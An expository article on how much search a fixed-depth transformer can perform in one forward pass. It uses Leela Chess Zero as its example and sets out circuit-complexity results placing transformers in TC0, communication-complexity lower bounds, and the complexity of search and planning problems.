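# How much search a fixed-depth transformer can do in one forward pass

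## Background: forward passes, search and circuit depth

A transformer is a neural network that turns an input into an output by passing it through a fixed stack of layers. One run through the stack is a forward pass, which produces one fragment of text in a language model or one move in a chess network. The number of layers is the same for easy and hard inputs, so the number of computational steps that can build on one another in one pass is also fixed. This limit matters most for problems that people and conventional programs solve by search, which means considering alternative sequences of steps and choosing among them by where they lead.

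Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine whose neural network normally works inside a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search program and had the network choose each move in one forward pass. The network has only 15 layers, yet it reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. For this network, the question is how many moves it could look ahead within those 15 layers.

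A network that picks its move or token in one forward pass, with no search program around it, is a search-free policy. Its lookahead is the number of steps into the future that its choice depends on. In chess, one step is a single player's turn, also called a half-move.

### Inside one forward pass

A transformer holds its input as a row of tokens, each of them a vector, or list of numbers. A language model's tokens are fragments of text. Leela's are the 64 squares of the board, with 768 numbers for each square. Every layer does two things in turn: attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network works on each token separately. Simplified from the definitions in Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, and leaving out a rescaling step, a layer computes for every token *i*:

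x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ V xⱼ  (attention)

x″ᵢ = x′ᵢ + F(x′ᵢ)  (feed-forward)

Here V is a matrix of learned weights, and αᵢⱼ is the share of token *i*'s attention that goes to token *j*. The layer computes these shares by scoring a "query" vector made from token *i* against a "key" vector made from each token *j*, then converting the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. A layer runs several of these attention heads in parallel (24 in Leela). F is a small network, identical for every token, that applies a linear map, a simple nonlinear function and a second linear map.

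Both formulas add their result to the token's current vector. After ten layers, the vector is its starting value plus the outputs of ten attention steps and ten feed-forward steps. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and a late layer can use what any earlier layer added to it.

Information in a forward pass moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Layer 3 runs once, before layer 12, so a result that first appears in layer 12 cannot return to layer 3 for more processing. A network that needs the same operation at two successive stages must therefore hold two copies of it at different depths. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used this ordering to study a newer Leela network. They altered one internal feature at one layer, let the rest of the pass run normally, and recorded which features in later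 layers changed.

A language model can feed results from the top of its stack back to the bottom only between passes, when the token that one pass produces becomes part of the input to the next. Chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate tokens before it answers, uses this feedback. Leela's policy network cannot do this, and its 15 layers give 30 stages in series, alternating between attention and feed-forward, for every position. Its width, the amount it can hold and process in parallel at one layer, is large, at 64 squares times 768 numbers, or about 49,000 values at every stage.

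### Search, internal search and imitation

In explicit search, a program outside the network generates moves, follows them to new positions and compares the results. Leela's program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations, explores the promising ones most, and calls the network to evaluate new positions. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) measured how much this adds. In a tournament among engines, a Leela policy network earned a rating of 2292 alone and 2858 with 400 search simulations per move. Search also raised the share of puzzles it solved in a chess test set from 88.6% to 99.6%.

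Internal search would mean that the layers themselves make the same comparison of alternatives during a pass. This is a stronger property than lookahead, because a network could represent the next few moves of one promising line, and use them to choose its move, without comparing that line with another. Jenner and colleagues looked for lookahead along a single line and left open whether Leela compares several.

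A network may also do neither. Jenner and colleagues give the example of the knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Forks are often good moves and have a recognisable geometry, so a network could learn to play them from the pattern on the board without representing what happens next. A network with enough such heuristics might play very well.

These possibilities are hard to distinguish by a network's play alone, because strong chess networks usually learn from the output of explicit search. Leela's network learned from the search results of an earlier version. Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers to predict the winning chances that the engine Stockfish assigned, after its own search, to 15.3 billion pairs of a position and a move. Their largest model, with 16 layers and 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans and solved 95.4%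 of the puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, so memorised positions cannot explain the result, but the network could have learned either good heuristics or some compressed form of the search itself. A network that plays the first move of a five-move combination has therefore not necessarily looked five moves ahead, since a heuristic may favour the same move.

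The model that reached 2895 is a borderline case of a search-free policy. It scores one candidate move per pass, so choosing a move takes about 30 passes, one per legal move. The passes are independent and can run in parallel, so they add width to the computation but almost no depth.

### Circuits: total work and parallel time

Complexity theory uses Boolean circuits to separate total work from parallel time. A Boolean circuit is a set of gates that turns input bits into an output bit. Each gate computes a function such as AND, OR or NOT of the bits that reach it, and the wires never form a loop, so signals move only forward, as they do in a forward pass. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, which measures total work. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth measures parallel time because, given enough processors, every gate can act as soon as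 its inputs are ready, so the longest path determines how long the answer takes.

Take the addition of eight numbers. It needs seven additions, and a person working alone does them one after another. Four people can finish in three rounds, by adding the numbers in pairs to get four sums, then two, then one. Now take eight pointers. Picture a row of numbered boxes, each containing the number of another box. The task is to open box 1, go to the box it names, and continue until eight boxes have been opened and the last slip read. Nobody knows which box comes fifth before reading the slip in the fourth, so the job seems to take eight steps however many people help. (A technique called path doubling brings it down to a few rounds, at the price of working on boxes that the chain never visits.)

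Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, use Sudoku to draw the same contrast. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on others. A batch of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the batch.

The depth a circuit needs also depends on how many inputs each gate can take. If each operation takes two inputs, adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* rounds. An attention head takes a weighted average over all tokens in one layer, so theorists compare transformers with circuits whose gates accept any number of inputs.

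Size also needs a limit, because without one, a limit on depth rules out almost nothing. A circuit two or three gates deep can compute any function if it has a separate gate for every input on which the answer is yes. For inputs of 100 bits, that could take 2¹⁰⁰ gates, more than 10³⁰. The usual limit is polynomial size, meaning at most about *n*ᵏ gates for an input of length *n*, with *k* fixed.

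### The complexity classes

A complexity class collects all problems solvable within a given budget. Eight of them matter here, from the smallest to the largest.

| Class | Budget | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates of any number of inputs | Adding two binary numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if at least half their inputs are 1 | Sorting; multiplication |
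| NC1 | Circuits of logarithmic depth and polynomial size, with at most two inputs per gate | Tracking five objects through a long series of shuffles* |
| L | A computer with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length, enough for a few pointers | Following a chain of pointers of any length* |
| NL | The same memory, plus guesses, where the answer is yes if some series of guesses succeeds | Reachability: whether a path leads from one node of a directed graph to another* |
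| P | A computer with polynomial time | Working out the output of a given circuit* |
| PSPACE | A computer with polynomial memory and no time limit | Who wins from a given position in Hex, on a board of any size* |
| EXPTIME | A computer with time exponential in a polynomial of the input length | Who wins from a given position in chess, on a board of any size and with no limit on the length of the game* |

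An asterisk marks a problem that is complete for its class. A complete problem belongs to the class, and every other problem in the class translates into it by a much simpler computation, so it is as hard as anything in the class. The shuffling problem is complete for NC1, so if constant-depth TC0 circuits could solve it for series of every length, they could also solve every other problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. If the classes differ, then no TC0 circuit can track the shuffles. The argument applies to transformers because Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that transformers with realistic numerical precision solve only problems in TC0. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) restates this result.

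A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a circuit class needs a separate circuit for every input length. Comparisons with ordinary computers make sense only if the circuits are uniform, which means that one simple program can write out the circuit for any length on request. Without that condition, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, even shallow circuits could have the answers to undecidable problems built in. For uniform circuits the classes form a chain:

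AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME

The first link is strict, meaning that the larger class contains problems the smaller one lacks, such as parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The space and time hierarchy theorems, which show that machines can solve more problems when given enough extra memory or time, prove that NL is strictly smaller than PSPACE and P is strictly smaller than EXPTIME. TC0 is therefore strictly smaller than PSPACE, and problems complete for PSPACE or EXPTIME are known to lie outside it. Problems complete for NC1, L, NL or P are only conjectured to lie outside TC0.

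In January 2026 *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) still described the separation of constant-depth from logarithmic-depth circuits as widely believed but unproven. Such statements now need a date, because AI systems have begun to settle many old questions in complexity theory. OpenAI's release of October 2026 included a proof that random choices add nothing to the power of L, but Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, judged that nothing in the release brought the P versus NP question closer to an answer. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the release's results in theoretical computer science, lists no separation of TC0 from NC1 or of L from P. Seven weeks later Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reported AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and expected a proof of P ≠ NP soon. A proof that TC0 and NC1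 differ would make the conditional limits on transformers unconditional, while a proof that they are equal would remove many of those limits.

All of these classes describe how the required resources grow with input length, not what is required at any single length. Ordinary chess has 64 squares and a finite number of positions, so in principle a table could hold the best move for each, and a shallow but enormous circuit could look it up. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their own theorem applies only to large enough inputs, so a practical transformer may solve small cases of a problem it can't solve in general. Liu and colleagues add that a problem can be serial in the worst case even though a parallel method solves most of the instances that arise in practice, or gets close enough to the right answer to be useful.

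### Possible weights and learned weights

Theorems about TC0 concern expressivity, which is whether some setting of a network's weights solves a problem. Learnability is whether training finds such a setting. If a theorem proves that no setting works, then no training run can succeed, regardless of its length or data. When a theorem proves that some setting works, the weights are usually written by hand, and training may never find anything close to them.

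Transformers can fail to learn parity even though suitable weights exist. Strobl and colleagues list a construction by Chiang and Cholak of a transformer that recognises parity. They also cite experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues in which transformers failed to learn the task on strings of 2 to 50 bits.

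## Proofs that a fixed-depth transformer stays within constant-depth circuits

The first proof that a transformer can fail at a simple problem whatever its weights also concerned parity. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved this for hard attention, in which each head copies from only the token with the highest score. Ordinary transformers use soft attention, a weighted average over many tokens, and some can compute parity. Over the next five years, theorists replaced hard attention and other simplifications with assumptions closer to real networks. Under those assumptions, fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC0, the class that constant-depth circuits with majority gates can solve.

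### Hard attention

Hahn's method is to fix a few input bits so that every head attends to them. Hahn showed that, for any hard-attention transformer and any fraction *C* below 1, there is a way to fix some of the *n* input bits that leaves at least *Cn* of them free and makes the output depend on at most *c* bits, where *c* does not grow with *n*. Once *n* is large enough, some free bit has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity of the string but not the transformer's output, so the transformer gets the parity of one of the two strings wrong.

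The proof removes one layer at a time. Some input bits can produce very high attention scores, and fixing those bits leaves each first-layer head with only a bounded number of tokens it could copy. The first layer then reduces to functions of a few bits each, and the same argument applies to the second layer. If each value at the bottom of the network depends on *c* bits, removing a layer raises that number to at most *c*(2ᶜ*kH* + 1), where *H* is the number of heads and *k* is a constant. This bound does not depend on the input length *n*, but it grows extremely fast with depth. With one head and *k* = 1, which is smaller than the proof needs, the bound is 3 bits after one layer, 27 after two and about 3.6 billion after three. For a three-layer network, the argument therefore guarantees an error only on strings of billions of bits.

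The method also proves that the transformer cannot check whether brackets match. It does not work on problems where one symbol can settle the answer, such as whether a string consists entirely of 1s, which a single head can solve by looking for a 0.

Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) replaced Hahn's case-by-case argument with a general one in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*. They showed that a constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can simulate any hard-attention transformer, which places these networks in AC0. They first rewrote the network so that each token just stores its own previous contents and, for each head, a copy of the contents of one token. Each token starts with its symbol, its position and the input length, which take about 2 log₂ *n* bits plus a constant. Each layer multiplies this by *H* + 1, where *H* is the number of heads. With depth and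 *H* fixed, a token holds O(log *n*) bits after the last layer, which is at most a constant times log *n*.

A value of that length has only polynomially many possibilities, so a polynomial-size circuit can list them all. The circuit looks up every attention score in such a list, compares the scores in pairs, and copies the value at the highest-scoring position. The argument holds however complicated the functions inside the network are. AC0 contains neither parity nor majority (whether a string has more 1s than 0s), so hard-attention transformers can solve neither problem.

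### Averages and majority gates

Real transformers handle majority easily, which shows that hard attention is too weak a model of them. In *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021) studied saturated attention, where a head averages equally over all tokens tied for the highest score. Earlier work had found that attention in several trained transformers is close to saturated. One saturated layer can compute majority because a head can give every token the same score, so that its output is the proportion of 1s, and the feed-forward step can then compare that proportion with a half. The team also trained one-layer transformers on majority, using strings that averaged 50 symbols. The networks generalised to longer strings, and those without position information generalised best.

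The counting argument of Hao and colleagues fails for saturated attention because a head can average over any subset of the tokens. There are exponentially many subsets, so a list of all possible values could be exponentially long. Merrill and colleagues still proved a constant-depth bound by storing numbers as floats, which are whole numbers scaled by a power of two. The sum of *n* floats of O(log *n*) bits each also fits in O(log *n*) bits. Circuits with majority gates can compute such sums in constant depth, so saturated transformers over floats can solve only problems in TC0.

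The proof did not cover soft attention, because the exponential function in it can turn short numbers into long ones. It also used non-uniform circuits, with no guarantee that one program could write them all out.

### The log-precision theorem, step by step

Merrill and Sabharwal closed both gaps by assuming that every value in the network has at most *c* log *n* bits, for some constant *c*, and can be computed within that much memory. Logarithmic precision lets a token store its own position and point to a few others, but one vector can't hold all of a long input, so the network must spread its work over many tokens.

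The proof begins by counting. A token's whole vector has *c* log₂ *n* bits, so it can take only *n*ᶜ different values.

Next, any function of so few bits can be computed by a small, three-level circuit that acts as a lookup table. NOT gates negate the input bits, an AND gate for each possible input outputs 1 only on that input, and an OR gate for each output bit combines the AND gates for the inputs on which that bit should be 1. For *m* output bits, this takes at most *n*ᶜ + *c* log *n* + *m* gates. With 1,024 tokens and 20-bit values, for example, *c* is 2 and the table has 1,024², or about a million, rows. Such a table can compute any function of these bits, including exponentials and divisions.

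A lookup table for the sum over all tokens in an attention head would need exponentially many rows, because the sum depends on *n* values at once. Merrill and Sabharwal instead convert each float to a long whole number, add these numbers exactly, and round the result to the available precision. The whole numbers can have polynomially many bits, since an exponent of O(log *n*) bits can shift a number by polynomially many places. Threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a chosen number of their inputs are 1, can still add *n* such numbers in constant depth *d*⊕.

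The last step is to connect the pieces. The circuits for different tokens and heads run side by side, so only the stages that follow one another add depth:

| Stage | What the circuit computes | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Input, once | Each token's starting vector, from its symbol and position | 3 |
| Attention, every layer | A score for each pair of tokens | 3 |
| | The sum of the scores, used to normalise them | *d*⊕ |
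| | Each token's vector times its normalised score | 3 |
| | The sum of these weighted vectors | *d*⊕ |
| Feed-forward, every layer | The token's new vector, from its old one and the heads' outputs | 3 |

The stages within a layer add up to 9 + 2*d*⊕. A transformer with *d* layers therefore has a threshold circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2*d*⊕)*d*

for every input length. For 15 layers, the number in the Leela network, the formula gives 138 + 30*d*⊕. Only the sums need threshold gates. Hard attention copies a token and adds nothing, which explains why AC0 is enough to imitate it.

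The circuit's size is polynomial in *n*, but at realistic widths it is far too large to build. Leela's 768 numbers per square come to 12,288 bits if each takes 16 bits. A lookup table for one feed-forward step would then have 2¹²²⁸⁸ rows, or about 10³⁶⁹⁹. With 64 tokens this corresponds to *c* = 2,048, and the table counts as polynomial because *c* stays fixed as *n* grows. Ordinary arithmetic circuits would do the same work with far fewer gates, but the theorem requires only that the size be polynomial. The gate count is therefore not a measure of what a given network computes.

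The circuit's depth grows in proportion to the number of layers, but a network with two layers and one with 200 are both in TC0, because the number of layers in each stays fixed as the input grows. Membership in TC0 therefore does not determine how many dependent steps a particular network can take. The theorem also does not apply to a family of networks whose depth grows with input length.

A fixed number of extra passes stays within the bound, since a constant number of constant-depth circuits stacked together still has constant depth. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) applied this to chains of thought whose length does not grow with the input. They proved that even a majority vote over polynomially many such chains stays in TC0, since the vote is a single majority gate. If TC0 does not contain all of L, the vote can do little better than chance at deciding which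 of two nodes in a graph is connected to a third.

### Uniform circuits and the logic FO(M)

The steps above show that a suitable circuit exists for each input length, but not that the circuits are uniform. To prove uniformity, Merrill and Sabharwal gave a program that uses O(log *n*) memory to write out the circuit for input length *n*. The program goes through the rows of each lookup table, computes the function on each row and prints the corresponding gate. It needs to store only a few counters, but it must also compute the network's functions within its small memory, so the theorem limits the memory used to compute each value as well as the value's length.

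In a second paper, *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a stricter condition, log-time uniformity. It requires a program that can answer questions about the circuit, such as the type of gate number 5,000 or whether a wire joins two given gates, in O(log *n*) time, which is roughly the time it takes to read the gates' numbers. The proof pads every component's circuit to the same size, a power of two, so that dropping the last few bits of a gate's number gives the number of its component.

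A stricter uniformity condition admits fewer circuit families, so it gives a stronger limit. Allender had already proved that log-time-uniform TC0 does not contain the permanent. For a matrix of 0s and 1s, the permanent is the number of ways to choose one 1 from every row without using a column twice. Log-precision transformers therefore cannot compute the permanent in general, and this result does not depend on any conjecture.

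Log-time-uniform TC0 has an exact equivalent in logic, called FO(M), for first-order logic with majority. A sentence in FO(M) can compare positions in a string, refer to the symbol at each one, and use the phrases "for some position", "for every position" and "for at least half of all positions". For example, FO(M) can describe the strings that consist of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s as those where at least half of the positions hold *a*, at least half hold *b*, and no *b* comes before an *a*.

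Merrill and Sabharwal proved that for every log-precision transformer that gives a yes-or-no answer, some fixed sentence of FO(M), first-order logic with majority quantifiers, gives the same answer on inputs of every length. Integer division is among the hardest problems in FO(M), so the transformer's answer on any input equals one bit of the quotient of two whole numbers that simple first-order formulas define from the input.

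The translation turns transformers into FO(M) sentences, but not the reverse. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that transformers cannot express many FO(M) sentences, and they conjecture that any transformer can be described by sentences that nest phrases like "for at least half of all positions" at most two deep. In the other direction, their log-precision paper shows how to construct a transformer with 2*d* layers that can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth *d* when the prompt contains a description of that circuit. Transformers can express all of TC0 when contentless filler tokens are added to the input.

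### Less precision and more

Real networks store numbers in a fixed format, often 8, 16 or 32 bits, regardless of input length. This makes them weaker than log-precision transformers on very long inputs. A head that averages over *n* tokens gives each a weight of 1/*n*, which rounds to zero when *n* is large enough. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a head with *p*-bit numbers can give nonzero weight to at most 2^(2ᵖ) tokens, however long the input is. Such a head resembles hard attention because it reads from a bounded number of places. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay had earlier described constant-precision transformers by a logic that cannot express the language of equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s, although trained transformers learn an even harder version of that language.

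The input length at which averaging fails depends heavily on the number format. Merrill and Sabharwal put it at 2¹³⁴ tokens for bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 2²⁶ (about 67 million) for the standard 16-bit float, and about 2,000 for an 8-bit float. Log precision is therefore a reasonable model of a 16-bit network at practical lengths, but 8-bit attention weights could limit what a network can compute on long inputs.

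The log-precision proof does not extend directly to higher precision, since a lookup table for *n*-bit values would have 2ⁿ rows. *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (Strobl, 2023) gave uniform circuits for saturated attention, also called average-hard attention, but only for an approximation with O(log *n*) bits. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) then showed that transformers with much greater precision are still within TC0 ("DLOGTIME-uniform" is the formal name for log-time uniform).

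Chiang replaced the lookup tables with circuits for arithmetic. Constant-depth threshold circuits can add, multiply and divide numbers with polynomially many bits, and Hesse, Allender and Barrington had shown in 2002 that they can also multiply *n* such numbers. The circuits approximate exponentials and square roots with the first polynomially many terms of a Taylor series, and the error is small enough to ignore. Chiang used these circuits to prove that soft-attention transformers with polynomially many bits per number remain in log-time-uniform TC0.

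The result even covers most soft-attention transformers with exact real numbers, namely those whose final score, the sign of which gives the answer, never comes closer to zero than some margin of the form 2^(−*n*ᵏ). Saturated attention needs no such condition. With rational weights and no rescaling step, each layer lengthens the numbers by a factor of at most about *n*, so after *L* layers exact arithmetic still needs only polynomially many bits.

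With unlimited precision, a transformer's power depends on what its feed-forward step may compute. Merrill and colleagues built a one-layer transformer over rational numbers that can recognise any language. If position *i* holds a 1, its token carries the value 1 divided by the *i*-th prime number, and otherwise it carries 0. Attention adds these values, so the string 101 becomes 1/2 + 1/5 = 7/10. The prime factors of the denominator, 2 and 5, show that the 1s are in the first and third places. The feed-forward step then uses this single number, which encodes the whole input, to decide whether the string is in the language. The construction allows that step to be any function, including one that no computer could evaluate. By contrast, Chiang's exact saturated transformers have ordinary feed-forward networks and stay in TC0.

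### Lower bounds that need no conjecture

The TC0 bound gives mostly conditional limits on particular tasks, and Hahn recognized in 2019 that unconditional limits would be hard to prove. A proof that soft-attention transformers cannot evaluate all Boolean formulas correctly would separate NC1 from a version of TC0.

Hahn proved that in a transformer with soft attention, changing one symbol other than the last in an input of length *n* moves the final vector by at most a constant divided by *n*. The network therefore cannot give sharply different predictions for two long strings that differ in one bit, as parity requires. This limits its confidence, but the network may still get the sign of its answer right, so the result is compatible with a hand-built transformer that recognises parity.

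Later unconditional results replace circuits with communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange when each holds part of a problem. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) uses it to study function composition in a single layer. The prompt lists the values of two functions *f* and *g* on *n* elements and gives an element *x*, and the layer must compute *f*(*g*(*x*)).

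Suppose Faye knows *f*, Grace knows *g* and Xavier knows *x*, and Xavier must compute *f*(*g*(*x*)). Faye and Grace may each send Xavier one message but may not talk to each other. Grace can tell Xavier the value of *g*(*x*). Faye does not know that value, so she has to describe all of *f*, which takes *n* log *n* bits. In one attention layer, the tokens that describe *f* can send the final token only a weighted sum, made up of *d* numbers, and the total of the weights through each head. With *H* heads and *p*-bit numbers, Faye's message therefore has *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits. If this is less than *n* log *n*, as it is when *n* is large, the layer cannot solve every instance.

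A layer with 24 heads that each return 32 numbers of 16 bits can carry 24 × 33 × 16 = 12,672 bits, so by this bound it must fail on some functions of about 1,230 elements or more. The argument doesn't work for two layers, because Faye could then learn *g*(*x*) before she replies.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the idea to any constant number of layers. Their theorem concerns decoders, the transformers behind language models, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The task, *L*-sequential function composition, consists of functions *z*₁ to *z*_L, a starting value *z*₀ and a query *w* with *L* − 1 parts. The network has to compute

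i₁ = z₁(z₀), and then iₖ₊₁ = zₖ₊₁(wₖ, iₖ) for k = 1, …, L − 1,

and output the last value. The prompt gives the functions in reverse order, starting with *z*_L, and ends with *z*₀ and the query. An *L*-layer decoder with *H* heads, *d* numbers per head and *p* bits per number cannot solve this task whenever

Hdp ≤ n^(1/16ᴸ),

where *n* is the prompt length and *L* is at most roughly log log *n*. The theorem allows the feed-forward steps to be arbitrary functions, so the difficulty comes entirely from moving information between tokens.

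The proof turns the network into a game for *L* + 2 players, one for each function, one for the starting value and one for the query. In each of *L* rounds, one per layer, a player can question the players whose material comes earlier in the prompt. Each reply has at most 2*Hdp* bits per token the questioner holds. The player who replies then forgets the question, because in a decoder no information flows from later tokens to earlier ones. The holder of *z*_L therefore never learns which entry of that function the chain will reach. It can't send all the entries either, because the functions at the front of the prompt are much longer than those after them.

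Chen and colleagues then track what the later players could have learned. After each round, they keep a large set of possible contents for the players at the front and another for the players behind. They choose the sets so that, once the contents behind are fixed, every choice in front produces the same messages. By induction, such sets still exist after all *L* rounds. At the end, the player holding the query has seen identical messages for many versions of *z*_L. These versions cannot all agree on every entry that the chain might reach, so at least two require different answers. The player must give the same answer for both and therefore gets at least one wrong.

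A decoder with *L* + 1 layers solves the task with heads and vectors whose size grows only as a power of log *n*. A one-layer decoder also solves it if it writes *L* steps of chain of thought. The theorem therefore distinguishes between *L* and *L* + 1 layers, which membership in TC0 does not.

This lower bound does not cover encoders, in which tokens attend in both directions, as in a chess network where every square can attend to every other. An encoder solves the same task with about log *L* layers. Chen and colleagues showed that a comparable lower bound for encoders would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. A threshold circuit needs at least about *n*² wires to simulate one attention layer, while the best lower bounds in 2024 excluded only circuits with slightly more than *n* wires.

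The theorem also doesn't apply to any network in use, because none comes close to meeting the size condition. For a two-layer decoder as wide as Leela, with 768 numbers of 16 bits per token, *Hdp* is 12,288, and the condition holds only for prompts of at least 12,288²⁵⁶ tokens, or about 10¹⁰⁴⁷. With a prompt of a million tokens, the right-hand side of the condition is about 1.06 for two layers, which is smaller than *Hdp* for any real network, and each further layer brings it closer to 1. The theorem proves that a decoder of fixed depth and width must eventually fail as the functions grow, but experiments are needed to find out whether networks of practical width fail on prompts of practical length.

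## Which search problems constant-depth circuits are thought unable to solve

TC0 circuits can search a fixed number of moves ahead. A search problem can fall outside TC0 only if the number of steps to consider grows with the input. Whether it does depends on how fast that number grows and how compactly the input describes the positions.

Take a player, White, who wants to know whether some move in position *p* forces a good position three moves later. Let E be 1 for positions that are good for White and 0 for the rest. The answer is yes if

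∃a ∀b ∃c E(p, a, b, c),

that is, if White has a move *a* such that for every reply *b* there is a move *c* that leads to a good position. Each "there is" is an OR gate with one input per legal move, and each "for every" is an AND gate. The levels alternate because the players do, so looking *k* moves ahead takes *k* levels of gates on top of the circuits that compute E. This is minimax, the rule that each side plays the move that is best for it. To handle numerical scores, a circuit can run one copy for each question of the form "can White force a score of at least *v*?"

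If a position of size *n* has at most *n*ᶜ legal moves, the circuit has at most *n*^(*ck*) leaves, which is polynomial in *n* for any fixed *k*. So if TC0 circuits can generate the moves and compute E, they can also run the whole search.

### Trees, graphs and chance

Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating an AND/OR game tree is complete for NC1 when the input is the full tree, of any depth, with a 0 or 1 at every leaf. The easier half of the proof shows that a TC0 circuit for evaluating these trees could replace any NC1 circuit. An NC1 circuit has two-input gates and depth at most *c* log₂ *n*, so it unrolls into a tree with at most *n*ᶜ leaves. Moving the NOT gates down to the leaves turns it into an AND/OR tree with the same output. The harder half shows that circuits of logarithmic depth can evaluate even lopsided trees, including those that are one long chain.

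Reachability is search with a single player, as in route finding. If edges can be crossed both ways, the problem is complete for L. It is at least as hard as following a chain of pointers, because if each pointer is drawn as an edge, the first box is connected to a box with no outgoing pointer exactly when the chain ends there. Reingold proved in 2005 that it is no harder, by showing that it can be solved with only enough memory to hold a few pointers.

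Reachability with one-way edges is complete for NL. It is in NL because a machine can guess the path one node at a time and remember only the current node. Every other NL problem reduces to it because the possible states of any NL machine form a graph of polynomial size, and the machine answers yes if a path leads from its starting state to an accepting one. OpenAI's proof that random choices add nothing to L does not show that L equals NL, because a randomised machine must succeed with a reasonable probability, while an NL machine needs only one successful series of guesses. *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI has posted a Lean version of the proof. Circuits of logarithmic depth can solve both kinds of reachability, but whether constant depth is enough remains open.

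Reachability becomes P-complete when an opponent is added. In the two-player version, White and Black move a token around a graph, each choosing the next edge at their own nodes, and White wins if the token reaches a target. Any circuit of AND and OR gates can be treated as such a game. Play starts at the output gate, and White chooses an input wire at each OR gate while Black chooses at each AND gate. White wins if play ends at an input of 1, and can force a win exactly when the circuit outputs 1.

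The rules are the same as for a written-out tree, but in a graph many lines of play can share a position. A graph of 100 nodes in 50 pairs, with each node leading to both nodes of the next pair, contains about 10¹⁵ lines. A tree would have to list them all, so the input would be much longer and a circuit could use many more gates.

Replacing the opponent with chance gives a Markov decision process, in which a planner chooses actions to maximise expected reward and known probabilities determine the next state. If a coin flip replaces each of Black's choices in the circuit game, White can reach a 1 with certainty exactly when the circuit outputs 1. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning is P-complete for processes with a finite horizon, with discounted rewards and with average rewards, and that all three become easy to parallelise when each action has only one possible outcome.

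*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, by Liu and colleagues, includes a theorem that making good decisions in certain Markov decision problems requires serial computation. They call a problem serial if it lies outside TC, the class of problems solvable by threshold circuits whose depth may grow as a power of log *n*, and they assume, as is widely believed, that TC is smaller than P. If so, even networks whose depth grew this slowly with the input could not solve P-complete planning problems.

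Approximation can remove much of this difficulty. The standard method, value iteration, starts from a rough estimate V₀ of each state's value and improves it in rounds:

Vₜ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ(s′) ]

Here R is the immediate reward, P gives the probabilities of the next state, and the discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, everything after the 44th step contributes less than 1% of the largest possible total. Each round consists of products, sums and maxima, which threshold circuits compute in constant depth. Forty-four rounds therefore approximate the values for a process of any size, and the whole computation stays in TC0. The problem is harder when the decisive reward is many steps away and γ is close to 1. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that in reinforcement learning, cutting value functions off at a horizon limits the serial depth they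 need.

### Games too large to write out

A quantified Boolean formula describes a game in which two players take turns setting *n* variables to true or false, and the first player wins if a given formula is true at the end. The game tree has 2ⁿ leaves, but the input contains only the formula. Deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete. The problem is in PSPACE because a program can explore one line of play at a time and reuse its memory.

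Chess on an *n*-by-*n* board is harder still. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that it is EXPTIME-complete by encoding a Boolean game already known to require exponential time in chess positions. The result depends on allowing games to last exponentially many moves. A rule that ended every game after polynomially many moves would put the problem in PSPACE.

A TC0 solution to any of the complete problems would make two whole classes equal:

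| Search problem | Complete for | If TC0 contained it | Outside TC0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax to a fixed number of moves | – | – | No, if TC0 can generate and evaluate positions |
| Evaluating a written-out AND/OR tree | NC1 | TC0 = NC1 | Conjectured |
| Reachability, two-way edges | L | TC0 = L | Conjectured |
| Reachability, one-way edges | NL | TC0 = NL | Conjectured |
| Two-player reachability; planning in Markov decision processes | P | TC0 = P | Conjectured |
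| Quantified Boolean formulas | PSPACE | TC0 = PSPACE, which is false | Proved |
| *n*-by-*n* chess | EXPTIME | TC0 = EXPTIME, which is false | Proved |

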